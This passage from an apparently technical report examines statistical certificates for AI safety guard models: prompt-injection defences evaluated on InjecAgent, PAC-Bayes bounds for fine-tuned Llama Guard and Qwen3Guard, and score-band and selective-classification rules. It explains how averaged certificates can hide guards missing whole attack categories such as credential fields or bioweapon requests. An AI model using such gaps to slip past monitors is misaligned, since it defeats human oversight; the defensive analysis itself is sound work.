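Target fields, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so a 1% cap on the average violation rate allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the system let through every attacked target field, even though the average violation rate was only 2.9%, under an overall cap of 10%.

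The same arithmetic applies to a guard's miss rate. If a guard misses six of 300 harmful items, we can certify a miss rate below 3.9%. If requests about biological weapons make up 4% of harmful items, the guard could miss nearly all of them without exceeding that bound.

To fix this, Rahman and colleagues give each role its own threshold and cap, set by conformal risk control on fields of that role. They also offer a high-confidence version that uses a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each group. Either way, a role with $n_r$ labelled fields can't have a cap below $1/(n_r+1)$. Target fields had 145 to 531 examples per model, which is enough for a 1% cap, but credentials, such as passwords, had at most 22. Rahman and colleagues therefore had to pool credentials with targets and commands. The certificate covers only the pool, so a high error rate on credentials could again go unnoticed. Even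 combined, the six models' 91 credential fields would support a cap of only about 3%.

In a replay of recorded agent runs, the method stopped every attack but also blocked or changed 31% of harmless fields. The share of tasks completed fell from 35% with no defence to 25% when the system restored trusted values in suspicious calls, and to 10% when it rejected those calls instead.

The certified rate also includes fields that nobody attacked. This made little difference in these tests, where attackers targeted 85–94% of the fields. But if only 1% of fields were attacked, a system that let every attack through would still meet a 1% cap. The paper's other version, which calibrates on attacked fields only, is a better choice for an operator with mostly honest traffic.

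### Certificates for what a model generates

Some certificates concern the model that writes the text, and two recent ones bound quite different things. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, check a response claim by claim as a model writes it. When a guard model flags a claim, the system goes back and writes that part again. They then compute a Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on the remaining risk, which they define as

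$$
1 - G(\text{safe} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{response}),
$$

where $G$ is the probability from the guard model itself. No human label enters the calculation. If the guard gives a harmful response a 99% probability of being safe, the response adds only 0.01 to the certified risk.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of this classifier. This is a bigger problem here because the same guard also filters the text. After filtering, most of the remaining harmful responses are ones the guard scores as safe, so its score is least informative about these failures. An operator who wants a bound on actual harm can have people label a random sample of the final responses and apply Clopper–Pearson to the number labeled harmful.

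The inequalities behind their main theorem bound only the average risk, although the theorem as printed appears to limit the risk of each response. With an average risk of 5%, one response in twenty could still be certain to be harmful.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The bound doesn't carry over to other prompts, because the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. The result also doesn't involve a guard. Applying Clopper–Pearson to sampled answers gives an upper bound, but if none of those answers is harmful, the lower bound is zero and the operator can't tell a very rare failure from an impossible one.

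To get a better lower bound, the algorithm searches the tree of possible answers. The probability of each path is the product of its token probabilities. The algorithm follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Searching only part of the tree can't overestimate the total probability of harm, so this lower bound is certain and needs no confidence level. The bound still depends on how the user defines harm, which in three of the experiments was a short list of forbidden words.

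The two bounds can be far apart. For one request about making an explosive, put to Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Sampling with the same budget gave an upper bound of 5.2%.

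## Certifying a fine-tuned classifier without held-out data

An operator that adapts a guard model to its own policy may have only a few hundred labelled items and want to train on all of them. That leaves no held-out data for bounding the error rate, and the error rate on the training items is too optimistic because the model was fitted to them. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this with a penalty that grows as training moves the model away from a starting point fixed in advance. Lamb and colleagues used such a bound to certify fine-tuned guard models and obtained upper limits on the error rate between 17% and 40%. Holding out a small part of the data would usually give a more accurate classifier and a lower limit on its error rate.

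### One bound for every model at once

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a single model. If the operator fixes the model before seeing the $n$ labelled items, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true risk by the observed risk plus a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, with failure probability at most $\delta$. With $M$ candidate models, the Bonferroni correction gives each an equal share of $\delta$, so the margin grows to $\sqrt{\ln(M/\delta)/2n}$ and the bound holds for all $M$ at once. For a network with billions of weights, $M is so large that the bound is useless.

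The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, the operator can give each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow that model a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. The total failure probability is still at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

$$
R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},
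$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is its risk on the training items. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, a model that has half of the weight gets a margin of 4.3 percentage points. A model with a millionth of the weight gets 9.2 points, only about twice as much, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the weight.

Statisticians call $P$ the prior. It expresses which models the operator expects to do well, and a bad guess makes the bound loose but not false. The operator must choose the prior without looking at the sample, and the sample items must be independent draws from the traffic the certificate covers.

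The full PAC-Bayes theorem also covers infinite sets of models, and systems that pick a model at random from a distribution $Q$ (the posterior). The penalty $\ln(1/P(h))$ then becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$
\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)},
$$

with an integral in place of the sum for infinite sets. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and large if $Q$ favours models to which $P$ gave little weight. For an operator that deploys one fixed model, it is just $\ln(1/P(h))$ again. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".

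### Why a short description earns a small penalty

One way to set the weights is to write each possible model as a string of bits and give a model whose string has $L$ bits the weight $2^{-L}$. If no string is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The penalty for a model is then $L \ln 2$, or about 0.69 per bit, however many models exist.

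Short descriptions get a small penalty because there are few of them. At most 1,024 models have a 10-bit description, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck. A yes-or-no label takes one bit, so a model whose description has more bits than there are training items could memorise every label. The bound therefore depends mainly on the number of bits per labelled training item.

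### Earlier bounds for whole language models

Researchers first used compression to get informative error bounds for image classifiers, and then for language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 in a highly compressible form. Their upper bound on its error in predicting the next token was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. For the same model trained normally, the bound was 100%. The result showed that an informative bound was possible for a language model, although the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

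*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. The sample is then so much larger that the method can use existing models and only round their weights to 2 bits each. The error bound was 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B and 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B. The larger model takes roughly 140 billion bits, which is only about 0.12 bits for each of the dataset's 1.2 trillion tokens. The guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts in the dataset, not new contexts.

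*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that tighten as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion. The bounds tighten because the number of weights per token stays the same while the variance of the loss and the error from rounding shrink.

All these bounds concern next-token prediction. A safety classifier has far fewer labelled items than a language model has tokens. But it also needs much less training, because a guard model has already learned most of the task. Lamb and colleagues therefore measure only the description length of the change fine-tuning makes.

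### What the certificate covers

Lamb and colleagues' certificate bounds the guard's risk on prompts from one fixed distribution, together with one fixed generator's responses to them. The generator's weights, sampling settings and system prompt must all stay fixed. The prompts may be hostile, as in the Egida benchmark, which consists of jailbreak attempts.

Each experimental certificate therefore applies to a particular source of text. The BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca-7B and the Aegis responses from Mistral-7B. Egida's responses come from ten open models, and its certificate covers that mixture but not any single model in it. OpenAI's moderation set contains only prompts. An operator whose guard screens a different model's output needs a labelled sample of that output.

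The original guard model must also be independent of the sample, so it may have been trained on similar data but not on the same items. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no overlap between their benchmarks and the guards' training data, but such overlap is hard for outsiders to rule out when the benchmarks are public. An operator avoids this problem by labeling its own recent traffic.

### LoRA-GT: fine-tuning with 80 bits

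Most operators fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of trainable numbers added to a frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The adapter is small compared with the model, but it still takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits in these experiments.

Lamb and colleagues start from a much smaller design called TinyLoRA. It splits each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ into standard factors and keeps the few strongest directions, $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. The adapted matrix is

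$$
W_0 + U\Sigma D V^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } D = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u.
$$

The $P_i$ are random matrices that anyone can regenerate from a seed, and training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. In the most compact version, all the weight matrices in a layer share the same $v_i$. With $u=1$, fine-tuning the 32-layer Llama Guard 3 8B means choosing 32 numbers.

Storing these numbers at 2 bits each takes 64 bits in total. Each rounded number is only a code, such as −1, 0 or 1, and turning it back into a weight requires a scale. The existing method stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which adds 512 bits and brings the total to 576. LoRA-GT, the new variant, uses a single scale for all layers, which reduces the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits, or 86% less.

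A shared scale makes the rounding cruder. At 2 bits, the smallest scale that doesn't cut off the largest number sets every number below a third of that size to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore also try smaller scales, which cut off a few large numbers but keep more of the small ones. Across 60 adapters rounded to 2 bits, this search reduced the average increase in training risk from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

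### From a training run to a certificate

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the guard model, the adapter design and the decoding software before looking at the labelled sample.
2. Fine-tune the adapter on the whole sample in the ordinary way.
3. Round the trained numbers, usually to 2 or 4 bits each.
4. Write down the rounded numbers, the scale and the random seed. Compress the file if that makes it shorter, and add one bit to record whether it is compressed.
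5. Add the bits needed to say which configuration was the best of those tried. This took at most 5 bits here, and 10 would be enough for a thousand configurations.
6. Measure the rounded classifier's risk on the same sample and compute the bound.

The guard's billions of weights do not loosen the bound, because they predate the sample. Failed training runs and discarded learning rates do not loosen it either, since the bound holds for every possible adapter at once, however the operator found it. A system prompt loosens the bound only if the operator used the sample to choose it.

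If the resulting description has $|h|$ bits, the penalty is

$$
K = \Big(|h| + \lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor + 2\big\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor+1)\big\rfloor + 1\Big)\ln 2.
$$

The terms after $|h|$ account for encoding the description's length, which the decoder needs to find where the description ends. In theory the prior uses the shortest program for each adapter, which nobody can compute. Any actual encoding is at least as long, so using its length instead keeps the bound valid.

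The bound itself is tighter than the square-root formula above. Lamb and colleagues write it as a minimum over a free parameter and show that it is equivalent to

$$
\mathrm{kl}(\hat{R}\,\|\,R) \le \frac{K + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n},
\qquad
\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.
$$

The function kl measures how surprising an observed rate $q$ would be if the true rate were $p$. The certified bound is the largest $R$ that satisfies the inequality.

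Take a 100-bit description, which is about what 80 bits come to with the seed and the other extras. Suppose the classifier gets 17% of 792 training items wrong, and the operator wants 95% confidence:

- Announcing the length adds 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits, so $K$ is 111 × 0.693, or 76.9.
- The confidence term is $\ln(41.8/0.05)$, or 6.7.
- Together they make 83.7, and dividing by 792 gives 0.106.
- The largest $R$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.17\,\|\,R)$ is at most 0.106 is about 0.38.

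The classifier's error rate is therefore at most 38%. Most of the gap between 17% and 38% comes from the 111-bit description, without which the same formula would give 22%. Using a separate scale for every layer would add 496 bits to the description and raise the bound to about 68%, which is above the 50% error rate of random guessing.

### Why an ordinary LoRA adapter gets no useful bound

One of the LoRA adapters for Llama Guard 3 1B takes 1,974,975 bits after rounding and compression. BeaverTails has 300,567 training items, so the penalty per item is

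$$
\frac{1{,}974{,}975 \times 0.693}{300{,}567} \approx 4.55.
$$

Even if this adapter made no training errors, the bound would be $1-e^{-4.55}$, or about 99%. The adapter has enough bits to store every label more than six times, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error rate on new items. An operator would need about 110 million labelled items to certify an error rate of 20% from a training error of 14%.

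The adapter's error on new items is low, but this kind of bound cannot prove it. That failure doesn't mean that the adapter memorised its labels.

### Results on five guards and four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three sizes of Qwen3Guard on each benchmark. The ranges below run from the best guard to the worst. Test figures come from items that were not used for the certificates. The LoRA column shows the version that did best on those items, so its figures are slightly optimistic.

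| Benchmark | Training items | LoRA, test error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-GT, certified error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are within two percentage points of the measured error, so a better bound could lower them only slightly, but on Egida they are 19 to 24 points above it. The best number of bits depends on the sample size. Generally, the lowest error bounds came from rounding to 2 bits on the two small benchmarks and to 4 bits on the two large ones, where extra bits add less to the bound.

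LoRA-XS, an intermediate design that takes a few thousand bits, shows how much the sample size matters. Its certified error was 21.3–24.3% on BeaverTails, a little higher than LoRA-GT's, but above 96% on Egida for every guard.

The small adapters are less accurate. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's, a difference Lamb and colleagues describe as generally slight. On Egida, the difference is 3 to 9 points, and three of the five guards make nearly twice as many errors, though the test set has only 196 items. Llama Guard 3 1B does worst on Aegis, where its error rises from 11.8% to 28.2%. On BeaverTails, most of the increase appeared before rounding, so it comes from training so few parameters.

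The same method certifies the Brier risk, which earlier compression bounds for language models did not cover.

| Benchmark | LoRA, test Brier | LoRA-GT, test Brier | LoRA-GT, certified Brier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Egida | 0.078–0.101 | 0.118–0.141 | 0.307–0.337 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.072–0.094 | 0.104–0.142 | 0.217–0.267 |
| Aegis | 0.081–0.087 | 0.118–0.182 | 0.142–0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 0.100–0.103 | 0.122–0.147 | 0.129–0.160 |

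Six of these bounds don't guarantee that the classifier does better than a constant score of 0.5, though Lamb and colleagues call all of them informative. A classifier that gives every item that score has a Brier risk of exactly 0.25, which we know without any data or certificate. All five Egida bounds and one of the bounds on OpenAI's set are above 0.25. The Brier certificates on the two larger benchmarks do guarantee a lower risk than the constant score.

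### Would a held-out sample do better?

Lamb and colleagues compared the PAC-Bayes bound with a held-out bound, computed from the errors on between 0.1% and 50% of the training data that they had set aside. With very little data set aside, the PAC-Bayes bound was lower on every benchmark, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI's set. The held-out bound became lower when around 10% of the data was set aside on those two benchmarks, and at 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

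Ten per cent of Egida is only 79 items, and even this comparison makes PAC-Bayes look better than it should, because the held-out formula used is looser than the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. For 8 errors in 79 items, the formula gives a bound of 20.4%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 17.6%.

More importantly, a held-out bound works for any adapter, so the operator can use ordinary LoRA. LoRA's error rate on Egida is roughly 8 errors in 79 held-out examples, which would give a certificate of 17.6%. That is less than half the PAC-Bayes certificate, and the classifier makes fewer mistakes. On BeaverTails, holding out 1% of the data would give LoRA a certificate of about 15%, below all five LoRA-GT certificates. These figures assume that LoRA loses little accuracy when it trains on slightly less data.

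Lamb and colleagues reply that safety labels are scarce and that the model can't learn from held-out items. That could be reason enough for an operator with a few dozen labels not to hold any out. On Egida, though, training on a tenth less data would have to add three to nine points of error to do as much harm as switching to LoRA-GT. Labelling 79 extra items would also take less than seven hours of annotator time, assuming a minute per judgement and five annotators per item, as Egida used.

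Choosing an adapter by its certificate can also reduce accuracy. For Llama Guard 3 1B on Egida, the LoRA-GT setting with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound (39%) had a test error of 20.4%. The setting that did best on a held-out tenth of the data had a test error of 16.8%, but its bound was 57%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the difference in test error was less than one percentage point.

Other work also favours held-out data. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) studied samples of about 30 to 60 items, where holding anything out hurts most. Its simple artificial tasks made it possible to optimise both the prior and the form of the bound. PAC-Bayes could then compete with the looser held-out formula, but the tighter one, Clopper–Pearson, still gave better guarantees. For neural networks in general, *Calibrating your confidence requires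 thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split.

One practical advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the operator can inspect the errors on the sample, adjust the training and try again as often as it likes. The penalty in the bound depends only on the final adapter's length in bits. Doing this with a held-out sample invalidates the simple bound, which is why the CRISP prompt search had to limit its checks. The advantage disappears when an operator certifies an existing adapter for a new generator. That takes a new labelled sample, and since the adapter was trained without it, the operator can use Clopper–Pearson.

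Some methods labelled PAC-Bayes still need held-out data. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) decides whether an LLM should answer or abstain using a score that measures how much more probable the model finds its own words than a simple baseline does. It sets the threshold for this score using 500 calibration examples, and reports answering 77% of questions at a 2% error rate. However, its main theorem bounds the average score, not the error rate. As printed, the algorithm calculates the threshold without using correctness labels or the 2% target, so it cannot guarantee that target without further assumptions.

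### What description length explains

Lamb and colleagues also argue that their method helps explain generalisation. A held-out bound depends only on the error rate and the number of items, so it is the same for a thousand-bit adapter and a million-bit adapter that make equally many errors. The PAC-Bayes certificate also depends on the adapter's description length. In 39 of 40 combinations of guard, benchmark and loss, the adapter types ranked in the same order by description length as by certificate. The size of the guard mattered much less. On BeaverTails, the certified error was 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 16.9% for the largest, which has over ten times as many weights.

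This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the certificate is calculated partly from description length. The test errors, which don't depend on that formula, suggest the opposite, since ordinary LoRA has by far the longest descriptions and the lowest test error for every guard on every benchmark. Although a short description can prove that an adapter did not succeed by memorising labels, a long one is no evidence that it did.

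Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over models with low and high training error. In one of their examples, with 500 items, the prior gives equal weight to a model that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time, and the bound after training is 6.2%. If the prior instead puts all its weight on a model with 10% errors, the bound is 15.5%, even though the average error under this prior is 10%, compared with 25% under the first. A tight bound therefore needs a prior that already gives enough weight to models with low training error.

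Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that many of the tightest bounds for image classifiers get a good prior by training it on part of the data, which makes the result close to an ordinary test on the rest. Lamb and colleagues avoid this because their prior uses none of the sample. Their prior is good because it favours small changes to a guard that the vendor had already trained to recognise harmful content. The certificates therefore show that a small change was enough to adapt Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard to a new policy, but they don't explain why those guards worked well in the first place.

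## What a certificate lets a blocking or escalation rule claim

A certificate for the overall error rate or Brier score covers all traffic, so it gives little information about the small groups of items that a system allows or blocks without review. To justify a threshold, an operator needs a bound that applies to the items the threshold affects. The most direct bound is an interval for the share of harmful items within a band of scores. An operator can also certify the error rate on all items the system decides without review, even when the system uses several models.

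### From an overall error rate to a miss rate

Lamb and colleagues certified an error rate of at most 16.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails. They don't convert this into a limit on the miss rate, but the conversion takes one line. Misses and false alarms add up to the total error rate, so neither part can exceed it. With a certified error rate $R$ and prevalence $\pi$,

$$
\text{miss rate} \le \frac{R}{\pi}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} \le \frac{R}{1-\pi}.
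$$

A little over half of the BeaverTails responses are harmful. If the share is 55%, the certified limit of 16.9% on the overall error rate limits the miss rate to 0.169/0.55, or 31%, and the false-alarm rate to 0.169/0.45, or 38%. The guard can't reach both limits at once, because either one alone would account for the whole 16.9%.

Suppose an operator certifies the same 16.9% overall error bound on its own traffic, where 1% of items are harmful. The limit on the miss rate is then 0.169/0.01, or 1,690%, so a classifier that missed every harmful item could still satisfy the certificate. To cap the miss rate at 10%, the operator would need an overall bound of 0.1%. More labels can't always tighten the bound that far, because the classifier's true error rate may be higher. Classifier B from the running example has a true error rate of 2.4% at this prevalence, nearly all of it false alarms,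 so even a perfect estimate of its error rate gives no limit on its misses. The operator should instead count misses on harmful items alone.

The 31% limit from BeaverTails applies only to harmful items, so it would carry over to traffic with 1% prevalence if the harmful items there looked the same. The 16.9% figure would not carry over, because a guard with no misses and a 38% false-alarm rate satisfies the BeaverTails certificate but would be wrong on 37% of the new traffic.

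### From a Brier score to confident mistakes and calibration

The lowest Brier certificate on BeaverTails is 0.129, for the smallest Qwen3Guard. Two more limits follow from it by short derivations that are not in the paper. The first concerns confident mistakes. If the guard is wrong about an item with at least 90% confidence, the squared error is at least 0.9², or 0.81. The average squared error is at most 0.129, so

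$$
\text{share of items wrong with at least 90\% confidence} \le \frac{0.129}{0.81} \approx 16\%.
$$

This adds almost nothing, because the same guard has a certified error rate of 17.4% across all confidence levels. Very different classifiers can also satisfy the same Brier certificate. One could score every item 0 or 1 and be wrong, with complete confidence, about 12.9% of them. Another could give every item a calibrated score of 0.15 or 0.85, so it would never make a mistake with 90% confidence.

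The limit is no better for an operator who allows everything scored below 0.02. A harmful item with such a score has a squared error of at least 0.96, so the harmful items allowed make up at most 13.4% of traffic. If only 1% of traffic is harmful, that limit would hold even if the operator allowed every harmful item.

The second limit concerns calibration. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, uncertainty minus resolution equals the average variance of the outcome among items with the same score, which can't be negative. The calibration term is therefore at most 0.129, and the root-mean-square gap between scores and frequencies is at most √0.129, or about 0.36. The ECE, binned by score, can't exceed that either. Most published audits found average ECEs of 0.10 to 0.25, so a guard could meet the certificate and still be worse calibrated than guards usually are.

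Lamb and colleagues' Brier certificates guarantee probabilities only on average over all items, although the paper describes them as guarantees on the probabilities used for thresholded safety decisions. A Brier bound doesn't usefully cap the loss at one particular threshold. Classifier C, for example, has less than half of A's Brier score but a higher loss under the running example's thresholds.

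### Why nobody can certify the probability for a single item

A 95% interval for the probability that a particular prompt is harmful would be a stronger guarantee, but Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) show in *Distribution-free binary classification* that such intervals can't be both informative and valid for every kind of traffic.

Two imaginary streams in which no prompt repeats show why. In the first, labellers would call any given prompt harmful half the time. In the second, every prompt has a definite label, and half are harmful, with no discernible pattern. Because each prompt appears only once, a labelled sample looks the same from either stream. But the true probability that a prompt is labelled harmful is always 0.5 in the first stream and always 0 or 1 in the second. A method that is valid for both must therefore give intervals that usually stretch from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. For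 95% intervals, the average width is at least 0.45 on some traffic, however many labels the operator has.

The same problem arises when nearly every item has its own score. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling turn each distinct score into another distinct score, so they don't solve it. Gupta and colleagues prove that neither method can guarantee calibration on all traffic, even with unlimited data. Both can still work well when the errors roughly match the shape their formulas assume.

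### A certified interval for each band of scores

Sorting the scores into a fixed number of bands removes the obstacle, because each band then contains many labelled items. The operator can estimate the share of harmful items in a band and put an interval around it. Gupta and colleagues prove that such intervals can hold for all bands at once. They don't turn them into a rule for safety classifiers, but the cost thresholds from earlier in the report suggest one:

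- Allow a band if the upper end of its interval is below the threshold for allowing.
- Block a band if the lower end is above the threshold for blocking.
- Escalate everything else.

Suppose the threshold for allowing is 2%, and 3 of 500 labelled items from a low-scoring band are harmful. The observed rate is 0.6%, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 1.5%, so the system can allow the band. But with a Bonferroni correction for ten bands, the upper bound rises to about 2.2%, so the system has to escalate it.

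The table shows five of the ten bands, with 500 labelled items in each and a blocking threshold of 0.6. The operator decided beforehand which bands to test for allowing and which for blocking, so each band needs only an upper or a lower bound, not both.

| Score band | Harmful items in 500 | Certified harm rate | Action |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Below 0.001 | 0 | At most 1.1% | Allow |
| 0.001–0.005 | 3 | At most 2.2% | Escalate |
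| 0.005–0.05 | 20 | At most 6.8% | Escalate |
| 0.80–0.95 | 320 | At least 58% | Escalate |
| Above 0.95 | 350 | At least 64% | Block |

The operator can now claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of the items in every allowed band and more than 60% of the items in every blocked band are harmful. Under the running example's costs, deciding automatically in these bands therefore costs less on average than sending items to a reviewer, even one who never makes a mistake.

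The scores serve only to sort the items, so they don't need to be well calibrated. A system that relies on classifier C's scores allows its whole low group, in which 20 of 900 items are harmful. The upper bound on the harmful share of that group is about 3.4%, so the band rule escalates it. In C's high group, 80 of 100 items are harmful and the lower bound is about 71%, so the rule blocks it. Classifier B, which is perfectly calibrated, leads to the same decisions.

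Either of two changes would let the system allow the second band in the table. The operator could label fifty more items from that band, which would bring its upper bound just below 2% if all of them were harmless. The operator could instead use fixed-sequence testing, which starts with the lowest band and moves up until one fails. If a second sequence tests the blocking bands from the top down, each sequence is allotted a failure probability of 2.5%, and the second band's upper bound is then 1.7%.

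Gupta and colleagues' own formula is looser than Clopper–Pearson. For $K$ bands, an observed harm rate $o$ in a band and $n$ labelled items there, the true rate differs from $o$ by at most

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2\,o(1-o)\ln(3K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{3\ln(3K/\delta)}{n}.
$$

For 3 harmful items in 500 and ten bands, this gives an upper end of 5.7% instead of 2.2%. Bands with little harm still need fewer labels, because when $o$ is close to 0, the first term of the formula is nearly zero and the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

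Escalated bands collect new labels as reviewers work through them, so the operator will be tempted to retest them every week until they pass, but repeated testing invalidates the ordinary bound. Gupta and colleagues also prove a version that holds at every sample size simultaneously. With ten bands and an observed harm rate of 0.6%, this version needs about 6,600 labels in a band to get the upper end below 2%, compared with roughly 600 for a single planned Clopper–Pearson test. An operator who expects to test only three or four times would do better to divide the failure probability among those tests.

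The operator must also set the edges of the bands without using the labels that the intervals are computed from. Gupta and colleagues set aside part of the calibration data to choose edges that put about equally many items in each band. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) later gave a guarantee that doesn't need this split. A moderation system loses little by splitting the data, because the edges depend only on scores, and unlabelled traffic provides plenty of them. The operator can then label a random sample from each band, taking more from the bands near a threshold.

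A band's harm rate is still an average. If 5% of a band concerns a topic where 30% of items are harmful, and the rest is harmless, the band's harm rate is 1.5%. With enough labels, the rule allows the whole band, including that topic. An operator who knows of such a topic can give it its own bands, but this requires more labels.

Intervals for bands also give a much better calibration guarantee than the Brier certificate. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the operator replaces every score with the midpoint of its band's interval, the new score is off by at most half the width of the widest interval. With ten bands of 500 items, that is about 6.4 percentage points in the worst case. The Brier certificate for BeaverTails used 300,567 items and allows a root-mean-square error of 36 percentage points. However, it covers the guard's original scores and needs no held-out data.

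### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction avoids fixed bands by adapting isotonic regression, the method that merges neighbouring groups until harm rates rise with the score. Vovk and Petej introduced it in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) because ordinary isotonic regression sometimes gives poorly calibrated probabilities. For each new item, the method works as follows:

1. Add the item to the calibration data as if it were harmless, run isotonic regression, and read off the item's probability $p_0$.
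2. Add it as if it were harmful, run the regression again, and read off $p_1$.
3. Report the range from $p_0$ to $p_1$.

Suppose 500 calibration items have the same score as the new item, 3 of them are harmful, and no neighbouring groups merge. Then $p_0$ is 3/501, or 0.6%, and $p_1$ is 4/501, or 0.8%. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the range narrows quickly as the calibration set grows. A wide range is therefore a sign of few similar items.

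This range is much narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval because its guarantee is weaker. If the new item and the calibration items are exchangeable, the probability computed with the item's true label is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which of the two probabilities that is. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples, a property that *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls marginal calibration. The true harm rate may therefore lie outside the range computed from the operator's particular sample.

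The difference matters when there is little data. If 50 calibration items share a score and none is harmful, the range runs from 0 to 1/51, or 1.96%. An operator who treated the upper end as a certified bound would allow items with that score under a 2% threshold. But if the true harm rate were 3%, a sample of 50 would still contain no harmful items 22% of the time. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 5.8%, which is above the threshold.

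Venn–Abers prediction is therefore better suited to repairing scores than to certifying a rule. It avoids the zero scores that isotonic regression gives to low steps without a harmful item. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives a formula for merging the two ends into one probability, which simplifies to

$$
p = p_1 - \frac{p_1^2 - p_0^2}{2}.
$$

When harm is rare, the squares are tiny, so the merged probability is almost equal to the upper end. For the group of 50 it is 1.94%, which is suitably cautious. The operator can compare this probability with its cost thresholds as usual. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) lists this use in decisions as an advantage of the method and introduces faster versions for large datasets.

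### Certifying the automatic decisions as a group

Some operators want to fix the error rate on everything the classifier decides by itself and then automate as much as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm for this called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). It takes any trained classifier, a confidence measure, a target error rate and a labelled sample that the classifier wasn't trained on:

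1. Sort the sample by confidence and set the threshold at the middle item.
2. Count the errors among the items above the threshold and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on their error rate.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to include more items. Otherwise raise it.
4. Keep halving the remaining range, then return the last threshold and its bound.

A sample of 5,000 items takes 13 steps, so each bound uses a failure probability of $\delta/13$. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers, with the confidence level set to 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it certified an error rate of at most 1% while the classifier decided 79% of the test images, and the measured error rate was 0.92%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the classifier decided only 21% of images with a 2% target.

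The proof has a gap because it assumes each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search chooses each one using earlier results on the same labels. A strict correction would cover every threshold the search could have reached, not just the 13 it visited. Fixed-sequence testing over a list of thresholds chosen beforehand avoids the problem.

Selective risk counts misses and false alarms together, and Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of the two for future work. An operator can control them separately by running the test once on allowed items and once on blocked ones. For allowed items, the selective risk is the share that are harmful.

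This share needs a cap well below the prevalence. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a system that allows everything already meets a 2% cap. Suppose instead that the operator certifies that at most 0.1% of allowed items are harmful, and the system allows 95% of traffic. The miss rate is then at most

$$
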